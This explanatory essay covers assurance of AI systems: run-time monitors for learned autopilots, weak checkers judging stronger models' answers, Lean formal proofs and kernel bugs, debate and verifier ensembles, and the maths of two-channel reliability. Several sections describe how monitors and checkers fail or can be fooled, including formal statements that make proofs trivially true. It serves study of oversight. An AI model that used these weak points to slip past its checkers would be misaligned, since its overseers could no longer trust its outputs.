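An aircraft failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing alone can't show this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that it would take around 115,000 years of failure-free running, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Aircraft makers therefore also need evidence from the design. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more of this evidence as the consequences of failure get worse, from level E (no effect on safety) to level A (could be catastrophic).

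A monitor changes which component needs the strongest evidence. Suppose a learned autopilot could fly a drone out of its permitted airspace and into the path of an airliner. On its own, the autopilot would need to meet the highest assurance level, and nobody knows how to show that a large neural network does. If an independent monitor tracks the drone's position and turns it back at the boundary, the autopilot and the monitor must both fail for a collision to happen. Engineers can then build the monitor, which is a small program, to the highest level and the autopilot to a lower one. How much lower depends on how reliable the monitor is and whether one cause could disable both.

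ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls this approach *run-time assurance* and offers it as an alternative to assurance at design time. The standards body ASTM wrote the practice for functions that developers did not build to traditional aerospace standards. The monitor and the backup, however, must meet whatever level the safety assessment dictates, according to a clause reproduced by the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of standards. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

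The 2021 edition is still current, and the Japanese Standards Association (JSA) lists it in ASTM's 2026 volume. The rules for learned models are less settled. According to *GURU*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration puts learned components through a development process with independent verification. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on a detailed standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

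*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for neural networks, predicts that EASA will accept the new standard as a way to comply with its coming rules. Under the standard, developers design and validate the model, then implement it and verify it on the hardware that will run it. This process produces evidence about the model itself, so it complements run-time assurance. Aviation will probably need both, since a review of certification methods cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) found none sufficient at every level of criticality.

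### Guard the model or assure the model?

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two views of how to make systems that contain AI safe. In the *dependability* view, engineers treat the AI as an untrusted black box and concentrate on assuring the guards around it. In the *trustworthiness* view, they try to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in limits. Bloomfield and Rushby favour dependability, and in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) they describe the choice as one between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI".

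The best argument for dependability concerns rare faults. In an example that Bloomfield and Rushby borrow from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, one system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion uses. Both fail about once in a million uses. A billion uses would reveal nearly all the faults in the first system, and its developers could fix them. The same number of uses would reveal only about 1% of the faults in the second, and fixing those would hardly change its failure rate. If learned models are like the second system, as Bloomfield and Rushby believe, even very long testing removes little of the danger. A guard that checks the drone's position protects against all 100,000 faults, including those that nobody has found. It also stays valid when the developer replaces the model.

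Even if a model outperforms every human expert, engineers may have no way to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The case for guards rests on this difficulty. It doesn't depend on Bloomfield and Rushby's further claim that large language models have no real model of the world and only reproduce statistical patterns in text, a claim that is hard to reconcile with what such models can now do.

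The best argument for trustworthiness is that many guards need AI to detect danger. A drone's monitor can get its position from conventional navigation equipment, but a car's monitor has to recognise pedestrians. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified guard would have received the same wrong information if it had relied on that software.

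A car's guard could use simple radar and emergency braking instead. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this would be crude. It would brake hard for a cardboard box and miss many dangers, since forward collisions are only some of the 37 accident categories in one US study. People would not put up with a car that relied on its emergency brake every few minutes, so even a well-guarded car needs a good model. Where no adequate guard exists, improving the model may be the only option.

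Bloomfield and Rushby therefore regard the two views as ends of a spectrum. They point to nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third, assured to a very high standard, shuts it down. The second system needs less assurance than the third because its job is to make shutdowns rare. A car could use a separate AI system in the second system's role, with simple emergency braking as the last resort. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) consider weak monitors a major bottleneck. In *Synergistic Simplex*, they prove conditions under which a monitor can use the untrusted model's output without losing its safety guarantee.

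The dependability argument is stronger when ordinary instruments can measure the danger, as with altitude, distance to a boundary or reactor temperature. If recognising the danger requires learned perception, some of the safety evidence has to be about the model, and nobody yet knows how to make that evidence as strong as the evidence for a simple guard.

### Why the method transfers poorly to diagnoses and legal answers

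Simplex relies on equations that predict what the machine will do next. The artificial pancreas can use it because researchers have equations for how insulin changes blood sugar. No comparable equations predict how a patient will fare over the next month if a doctor mistakes a blood clot in the lung for a chest infection, and a legal opinion has no state, such as a position or speed, to put into an equation. Without a state and a way to predict it, engineers can't calculate a recoverable region, so the decision module has no boundary at which to switch.

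The method also needs a safety rule that a program can check, such as "stay 1,500 feet apart". A rule that a diagnosis must be correct is harder to use, because a program that could check it would have to be good at diagnosis itself. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about general office work with language models, where people tend to recognise a good answer but can't write down in advance what makes it good. Narrower rules, such as the dose ceiling in the hospital example, cover only the errors that somebody thought of.

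Finally, there is often no safe fallback. A car can stop and a drone can land, but a patient with chest pain who gets no diagnosis may die of a heart attack, and a client who gets no legal answer may miss an appeal deadline. Even the most cautious answer can do harm. A system that treated every headache as a possible brain tumour would send thousands of healthy people for scans and delay the scans of people who need them.

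There is usually time to check text before using it. A law firm can hold back a memo for an hour while someone checks it, whereas the car in the braking example has half a second. Some outputs can also be checked by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby mention plans, schedules and software code, where it doesn't matter how the AI produced the result as long as it passes a reliable verification tool. A simple program can confirm that every case cited in a legal memo exists, but deciding whether those cases support the argument takes a checker that can understand them.

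## When can a weaker checker judge a stronger model's answer?

A weak checker can judge a strong model's answer if checking is much easier than answering. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. Someone who tries dividing by each prime number in turn won't succeed until the 23rd, 83. If a model answers 83 and 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm it within a minute, without knowing how the model found it. The gap widens with larger numbers. Factoring a number with several hundred digits could take ordinary computers longer than a lifetime, but a phone can multiply the factors almost instantly.

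The factors are a *certificate*, evidence that lets a simple procedure confirm an answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions another kind, from optimisation, which can show that no better solution exists. Suppose a hospital has four hours of scanner time left and every scan takes an hour. An urgent scan is worth 3 points and a routine scan 2, and only three patients need urgent scans. A model proposes three urgent scans and one routine scan, worth 11 points.

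The checker can confirm that 11 is the maximum without trying other plans. It needs only two numbers from the model: 2 points for each hour and 1 point for each urgent patient. An urgent scan uses one hour and one urgent patient, which total 3 points, exactly the scan's value. A routine scan uses one hour, which is 2 points, also its value. So no plan can be worth more than the total for all the available hours and urgent patients, which is 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11 points. The same check works for a plan with thousands of scans, where finding the best plan takes far more computation than checking it.

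In both examples the untrusted model has the hard job of finding the certificate. A false certificate fails the check no matter how capable the model is, so the hospital could switch to a more capable model and keep the same checker. But the adjudicator has to reject a correct answer if the model can't supply a certificate for it.

### Formal proofs

An ordinary written proof is a poor certificate because it skips steps the author considers obvious, which only an expert can fill in. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, announced in 2013, eventually ran to more than 500 pages. A *formal proof* breaks the argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

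Many AI developers write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains a statement of the theorem and a proof. Lean's *kernel*, a comparatively small program, checks that every step of the proof follows from Lean's rules, but it cannot come up with proofs.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a very short time. Human mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the model proved it in every dimension, which also settled the Kakeya conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, as 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The Lean kernel needed no information about waves to check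 the proof, because it applied the same rules that it would apply to a student's exercise.

OpenAI published both versions, and in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* it calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data". Mathematicians can rely on the theorem now, but they still have to work out why it is true and what else the method can do.

Until 2026, such checks were rarely practical for long proofs, because experts had to translate them into Lean slowly. In September, Anthropic announced that AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November, the same job took 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math then translated the classification of finite simple groups, a result that spans tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers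 in the process, all minor and correctable. The untrusted model can now write both the answer and the certificate without making the checker more complex.

But the kernel is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the false proof to a check missing from the kernel. He reports that the developers posted a fix one hour after someone reduced the disproof to a short demonstration of the bug. An independently written kernel, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. The copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let it accept the proof.

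Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and users can run all of them on the same proof. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche can never accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the proof is sound. The official kernel checked this proof, so an older checker confirmed a more trustworthy one that an AI model had built. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura warns that con-leche could still fail because of a bug in the compiler that turns its code into a running program. The developers therefore made a second version in another programming language. The extra checking takes little time, as con-leche gets through Lean's main mathematics library, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds.

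### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't confirm that the statement means what its author intended.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. An example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, makes the same claim about all "natural numbers". It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because it makes the statement false, so no proof of it will pass. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, the theorem would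 be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of a line or two.

Someone therefore has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. Another of OpenAI's October results, about the zeros of a function that governs the spacing of prime numbers, has a 199-page written proof. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's established library, so Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) see little room for cheating. Other statements are much longer. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, to understand Axiom's version of the classification of finite simple groups. As of mid-November, Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

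OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but according to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. An adjudicator that checked only whether Lean accepted the file would treat about one in eight of these papers as verified, even though nobody had formally checked their main claim.

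A more recent case is the six papers OpenAI published in December 2026 on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. The Lean proof establishes that at least one exception exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exceptions, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out. The papers disprove the conjecture by two methods, only one of which has a Lean proof. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, has started to write one for the other method. For now, an adjudicator should accept that the conjecture is false and escalate the rest to mathematicians.

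The written proof and the Lean proof can also be different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two for OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow and found that they do not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem on its own, but someone who studies the written proof to learn the method is reading an argument that Lean has not checked. They also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. In that sense, the problem is even harder than predicting whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. But this result concerns the worst case, and a mathematician can usually tell whether nine lines of Lean express the intended claim.

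### Judging an answer by its reasoning

Most answers have no certificate. If a model diagnoses a rash or interprets a contract, the checker can only read the model's reasoning and judge whether it is sound. Zhou and colleagues measured how well language models do this on questions with known answers. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open-source models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and each model both answered questions and checked answers. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions of college-level knowledge and 901 problems in logic and scientific reasoning.

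Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem. The researchers picked eight from each set for the checkers to judge, four right and four wrong where possible. A checker saw the problem and one of these answers, but not the official answer, which the researchers had. It worked through the reasoning in writing and then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.

Checkers raised more false alarms (rejections of correct answers) as problems got harder, while the catch rate showed no clear trend. This is probably because checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. On hard problems, their own solutions were more often wrong, so they rejected correct answers that disagreed with them. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems.

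The strength of the answering model mainly affected the catch rate. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues calculated catch rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop doesn't simply reflect stronger models failing on harder problems. Alibaba developed both Qwen models, and they may share some mistakes, which could explain part of the difference. But the trend held for nearly all the checkers and in all three subject areas.

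Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models tend to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a checker can spot without understanding the problem. A strong model may overlook one case at the start and then reason correctly from there, so every later line fits with the ones before it. The researchers had another language model look for surface errors in the answers, and it found fewer in those from stronger models.

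To see the effect on residual error, suppose the weaker model gets 400 of 1,000 answers wrong, the stronger one gets 100 wrong, and the checker has a 5% false alarm rate for both.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before the check | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Catch rate | 68% | 17% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 128 | 83 |
| Correct answers accepted | 570 | 855 |
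| Residual error | 18% | 9% |

The stronger model is still the better choice, because its error rate after checking is half the weaker model's. But the check cuts the weaker model's error rate by more than half and barely changes the stronger one's. A hospital that tested the checker only on the weaker model would badly overestimate how well it catches the stronger model's errors, so it should measure the catch rate again whenever it changes the model.

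How much a stronger checker helps depends on the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues scored checkers by averaging the share of wrong answers they caught and the share of correct answers they accepted, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Across all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at checking. On problems of medium difficulty, the score rose steadily with the checker's ability. On easy problems, most of the gain came only once a checker could solve about 90% of them. On hard mathematics problems, the score levelled off at around 0.65, and on hard problems in the other two areas it did not improve.

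These results also affect which models are worth paying for. Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes. For the strongest answering models, replacing the small checker Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o made little difference, and neither checker raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

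The main trends held in further tests of a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so the 17% catch rate is not a forecast for them. But the explanation gives some reason to worry, because if better models make fewer but less obvious mistakes, a checker that relies on surface errors will catch a shrinking share of them. A checker that improves as fast as the answering model might keep up, but it would be as hard to trust as that model.

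### Combining many weak checkers

If one weak checker misses too much, several different ones may do better. Watts and Sokol gave equal votes to six copies of one checking model. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) used up to 33 different checkers with 7 to 72 billion parameters and gave more weight to the accurate ones. They had Llama 3.3 70B write many answers to each question and used the checkers' combined scores to choose one.

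The weights matter because the checkers' success rates at picking a correct answer differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points. Using the correct answers to set the weights gained up to 11.2 points over a plain average of the scores. In practice nobody has the correct answers, and weights learned from labels for only 1% of the questions did much worse.

Their method, Weaver, gets around this by estimating each checker's accuracy from how often the checkers agree. Suppose three checkers make mistakes independently, each does better than chance, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Checkers A and B give the same verdict on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If A is right with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. Each pair gives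 one such equation, and the only accuracies that fit all three are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C, which can be found without marking any answers. Weaver allows each checker to have different accuracies on right and wrong answers, so it also needs a rough estimate of how many answers are correct, which it gets from a few labelled questions.

Once the accuracies are known, the votes can be weighted. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and A rejects an answer that B and C accept. The odds that the answer is correct are (0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.67, or a probability of 40%. A majority vote would accept the answer, but the weighted vote rejects it because A's vote carries more weight than B's and C's combined.

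When Weaver chose among its answers, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% on tests of mathematics and reasoning, about the same as o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. This was 13.5% better than choosing the most common answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a small model, with 400 million parameters, to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%. A model with less than a hundredth of Llama's parameters can therefore usefully judge Llama's answers, at least on the kinds of questions it was trained on.

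Weaver's task was easier than an adjudicator's in one respect, because it only had to pick the best of many answers, even if none was good enough to use. An adjudicator given one proposed dose has to decide whether to reject it. Weaver's basic equations also assume that the checkers' mistakes are independent. If B and C shared a misconception, they would agree more often than their accuracy justified, and the method would overestimate how accurate both were.

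### Checking steps and sources

Another remedy is to give the checker smaller questions. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained one checker on human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions, and another on whether the final answers were right. Each checker chose among many solutions to each problem. The checker trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other checker and 70% for a majority vote.

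Part of the gain probably comes from better information in training, since a final answer doesn't show which step went wrong and can be right even when the reasoning is bad. Small steps are also easier to judge. In the hospital example, a checker that could not choose an antibiotic might still confirm that the model copied the patient's weight correctly, used the right formula for kidney function and got the arithmetic right.

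Splitting an answer into steps gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. If a solution has 20 steps and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, independently, it will reject 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of correct solutions. Checking each step also doesn't help much with the mistakes that Zhou and colleagues found in strong models. If a proof covers positive and negative numbers but omits zero, every step may be sound. The checker also has to judge whether the steps together answer the question, which can be as hard as judging the whole solution at once.

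A weak checker can also make up for what it doesn't know by looking things up. In *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), Wei and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model by today's standards, split long answers into separate facts and check each one with Google Search. On about 16,000 facts, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found the model right in 76. Using the model also cost less than a twentieth as much as using the annotators.

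A look-up of this kind could stop the 280 mg dose that the pharmacists' program would have let through. A checker with a database of drug interactions could find the clash with the patient's other drug without understanding why the two interact. It would still depend on the database being complete and on the patient's record listing every drug. Sources are less useful when the model's mistake is in how it weighs the facts. A checker that uses a database to confirm a patient's fever and cough still can't tell from it whether pneumonia is the best explanation.

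Calculators and programs that run and test code work similarly, and they give more definitive results than a search engine. A model that translates a claim into Lean and runs the kernel is also using a tool, and the result is reliable only if the translation is accurate.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two strong models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. The hope is that a false argument has a weak point that the opponent can find even if the judge can't. The judge then only has to decide whether the objection is sound. For example, if one model recommends 480 mg of the antibiotic, the other might point out that the patient's latest blood test shows failing kidneys. A judge who wouldn't have thought to check the test can read the result and see that it matters.

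Khan and colleagues tested whether debate helps weaker judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a strong model argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that only they could read. They could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Weaker models judging the question chose the right answer 48% of the time without a debate and 76% with one. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%.

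The genuine quotations gave the judge something close to a certificate, which may explain much of the improvement. A debater could misinterpret the story but could not invent a passage. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. When the judge had the same information but was less capable, as in mathematics and logic problems, the results were mixed.

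Debate also fails if neither model detects the flaw, for instance because both tend to miss the same kind of error. Because it requires at least two long arguments for every answer, a hospital would probably keep it for cases that a quicker check had already marked as doubtful.

Weak filters also have a theoretical limit. In 2025 Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some language models respond to harmful prompts that no filter with much less computing power than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. Requiring a certificate partly avoids this problem, because the filter can reject any output without a proof and doesn't have to recognise every harmful one. A hospital that required certificates would lose most of the model's advice, since very few medical answers can come with a proof.

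## How reliable is the combined system?

Suppose a hospital's model is wrong in 5% of cases, and its checker catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are wrong and 9,500 are correct. The checker rejects 400 of the wrong answers and 475 of the correct ones. That leaves 100 wrong answers among the 9,125 it accepts, a residual error of about 1.1%. The checker rejects 8.75% of all answers, and more than half of those are correct.

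Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If the model is wrong with probability *e*, the catch rate is *c* and the false alarm rate is *f*, then

residual error = *e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The rule is easier to apply to odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is correct are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. An acceptance multiplies them by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*), here 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which raises them to about 90 to 1. With a catch rate of 17%, which one checker had on a strong model's mathematics, the multiplier is only 0.95/0.83 = 1.14 and the residual error is 4.4%. If a checker rejects correct answers as often as wrong ones, the multiplier is 1 and its acceptances don't change the odds, however many errors it catches.

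Residual error covers only the answers that the checker accepts, but patients also receive the fallback's answer when the checker rejects one. In 10,000 cases, the checker misses 100 errors. If the fallback is wrong in 15% of the rejected cases, it adds another 131, and 2.3% of patients get a wrong answer. With the 17% catch rate, the checker misses 415 errors and the fallback adds 84, for a total of 499, compared with 500 without any check.

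All of this assumes a catch rate measured on the model's own errors, not on errors that testers made up.

### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

A hospital often knows only each component's individual failure rate. Suppose one model misses a diagnosis in 10% of cases, another misses it in 5%, and a patient comes to harm only if both miss it. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct rate of joint failure, 0.5%, only if the errors are independent. If the first model also misses every case that the second one misses, both fail in 5% of cases, and adding the first model to the second does not reduce the risk of harm.

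The exact formula is

P(both fail) = *p*A × *p*B + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two models tend to fail on the same cases. In this example it can range from −0.5 percentage points, if they never fail together, to +4.5.

Models can fail together even if their developers never spoke to each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of patients have unusual symptoms. The first model misses half of these cases, the second misses a quarter, and neither misses any others, which gives the same overall miss rates of 10% and 5%. Even if the errors are independent among the unusual patients, both models miss 12.5% of them, or 2.5% of all patients, which is five times the product of the overall rates. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses the same explanation, taken from earlier work, for why programs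 written by separate teams can't be expected to fail independently.

The covariance is hard to measure for rare failures. To show directly that two programs fail together less than once in a million cases, engineers would need to run millions of cases, as many as they would need to test the pair as a single program. For a system with one software channel and one hardware channel, *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives an upper bound from the software's overall failure rate and how difficulty varies for the hardware. Engineers may well know how difficulty varies for hardware, but they usually don't know this for a learned model.

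### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. It came from one author's work in the early 1990s on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own, so engineers call the pair a 1-out-of-2 system.

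The secondary system is simple enough that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask how likely it is to be imperfect, instead of how often it fails. A perfect system, in their sense, will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. They call the secondary system *possibly perfect* because the claim that it is perfect may be wrong.

Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. The system fails only if both fail on the same demand. If B is perfect, that can't happen. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that B fails every time A does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect:

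P(system fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

Here *p*B is the probability that B is imperfect. Multiplying the probabilities is valid because imperfection is a permanent property of B that doesn't depend on the current demand. Learning that B contains a fault somewhere doesn't make A any more likely to fail on that demand.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains this with two urns. The first holds every demand that the reactor might make, and its black balls are the demands that A would get wrong. The second holds every program that similar teams might have written for channel B, and its black balls are the faulty programs. Each demand is a draw from the first urn and building B is a draw from the second, so neither draw affects the other. Two ordinary channels, however, would both have to handle the same demand, and a hard demand may be hard for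 both.

Some faults affect both channels, such as a broken shared sensor or a misunderstanding about when the reactor should shut down. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for these, so the bound becomes roughly *C* + *p*A × *p*B. With what they consider cautious values, *C* is 1 in 100,000, A fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The bound is then 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If the reactor makes two demands a year for 50 years, the chance that it ever fails to shut down is at most about 0.2%.

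If *p*A and *p*B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of *C*. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for shared faults. Once the product is much smaller than *C*, improving either channel barely lowers the bound.

### False activations

Either channel in a 1-out-of-2 system can also shut down the reactor unnecessarily, so a second channel adds false activations. A missed shutdown can happen only when a shutdown is needed, perhaps twice a year, but an unnecessary one can happen at any moment. When Littlewood and Rushby add up the risks, they multiply the harm from a missed shutdown by how often a shutdown is needed, but they don't reduce the harm from false activations in this way.

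They also analyse a design closer to an adjudicator, in which a complex channel does all the work and a simple monitor can only raise an alarm. Apart from faults in shared parts, the rate of undetected failures is at most the complex channel's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the channel fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is one undetected failure in a million hours. Aircraft guidelines use a similar argument to suggest that a level C channel with a level A monitor can meet level A requirements.

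Showing that the monitor will not raise false alarms may require much stronger evidence. Where false alarms have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest a probability of imperfection as low as one in a million, unless tests have also shown that false alarms are rare. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, the data showed the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The designers had considered that rate implausible, so the monitor treated it as a fault in the aircraft's data system. The aircraft was in a series of stalls and really was rolling that fast. The monitor reset the system, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

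The monitor on Flight 903 did what its designers had specified, so it could have been perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. But the rule it applied was a poor sign of the fault it was meant to detect. Littlewood and Rushby point out that how well a rule matches the real danger varies from case to case, so it has to be measured as a rate. Likewise, the product bound could cover the hospital's dosing program only for doses above the ceiling. For other wrong doses, the hospital still has to rely on a catch rate.

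An attempt to prevent false alarms can disable a good monitor. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The computer that controlled fuel transfers gave the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer, which acted as the adjudicator, discarded its alarm because it was designed to ignore that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data.

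### Uncertainty about the probabilities

The product bound assumes that *p*A and *p*B are known, but safety assessors have to estimate them, and doubts about one may raise doubts about the other. If channel A fails in testing, for example, the assessors may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the system has to do, which would make them less confident in B too.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, handle this with a rule they sum up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessors are 95% confident that *p*A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that *p*B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. The rule adds the doubts of 5% and 10% to get 15%, which is the worst case, where they never overlap. It therefore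 holds however the two beliefs are related.

An 85% confidence level doesn't limit how bad things could be in the other 15%. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessors are 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that B has less than a 1% chance of being imperfect. The average failure probability could still be as high as 5%, because these beliefs allow a 5% chance that the system always fails. If the assessors are also certain that A fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000 and that B has at most a 10% chance of being imperfect, the highest possible average drops to about 5 in a million. Assessors therefore need a defensible worst case as well as a good estimate.

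Testing alone gives little support for the claim that a program is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues studied how the probability of perfection should change as a program runs without failing, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*. Under the most cautious assumptions, the probability does not rise even after infinitely many successful tests, because a program with a tiny failure rate would probably pass them too. The 2017 paper therefore accepts a channel as *quasi-perfect* if it fails so rarely that no failure is expected in the system's lifetime.

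This helps, but only after a great deal of testing. In one illustrative example, the assessors' upper bound on the chance that B is not quasi-perfect is 78% after one successful test, still 74% after 100,000, and about 0.01% after ten million. Where nobody can run ten million realistic tests, most of the confidence in B has to come from its simplicity and from proofs about its design.

For two ordinary channels, Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest that assessors state how confident they are that the channels fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the earlier example with failure rates of 10% and 5%, assessors who are 90% confident could use 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95% as a bound, more than half of which comes from their 10% doubt.

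### Could a neural checker be possibly perfect?

A language model that checks diagnoses almost certainly could not be perfect. One observed error disproves perfection, and a checker that catches 80% of errors has already missed many. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the product bound implies only that the system fails no more often than the untrusted model. The checker may still be very useful, but showing that requires measured catch and false alarm rates, which bring back the problem of covariance.

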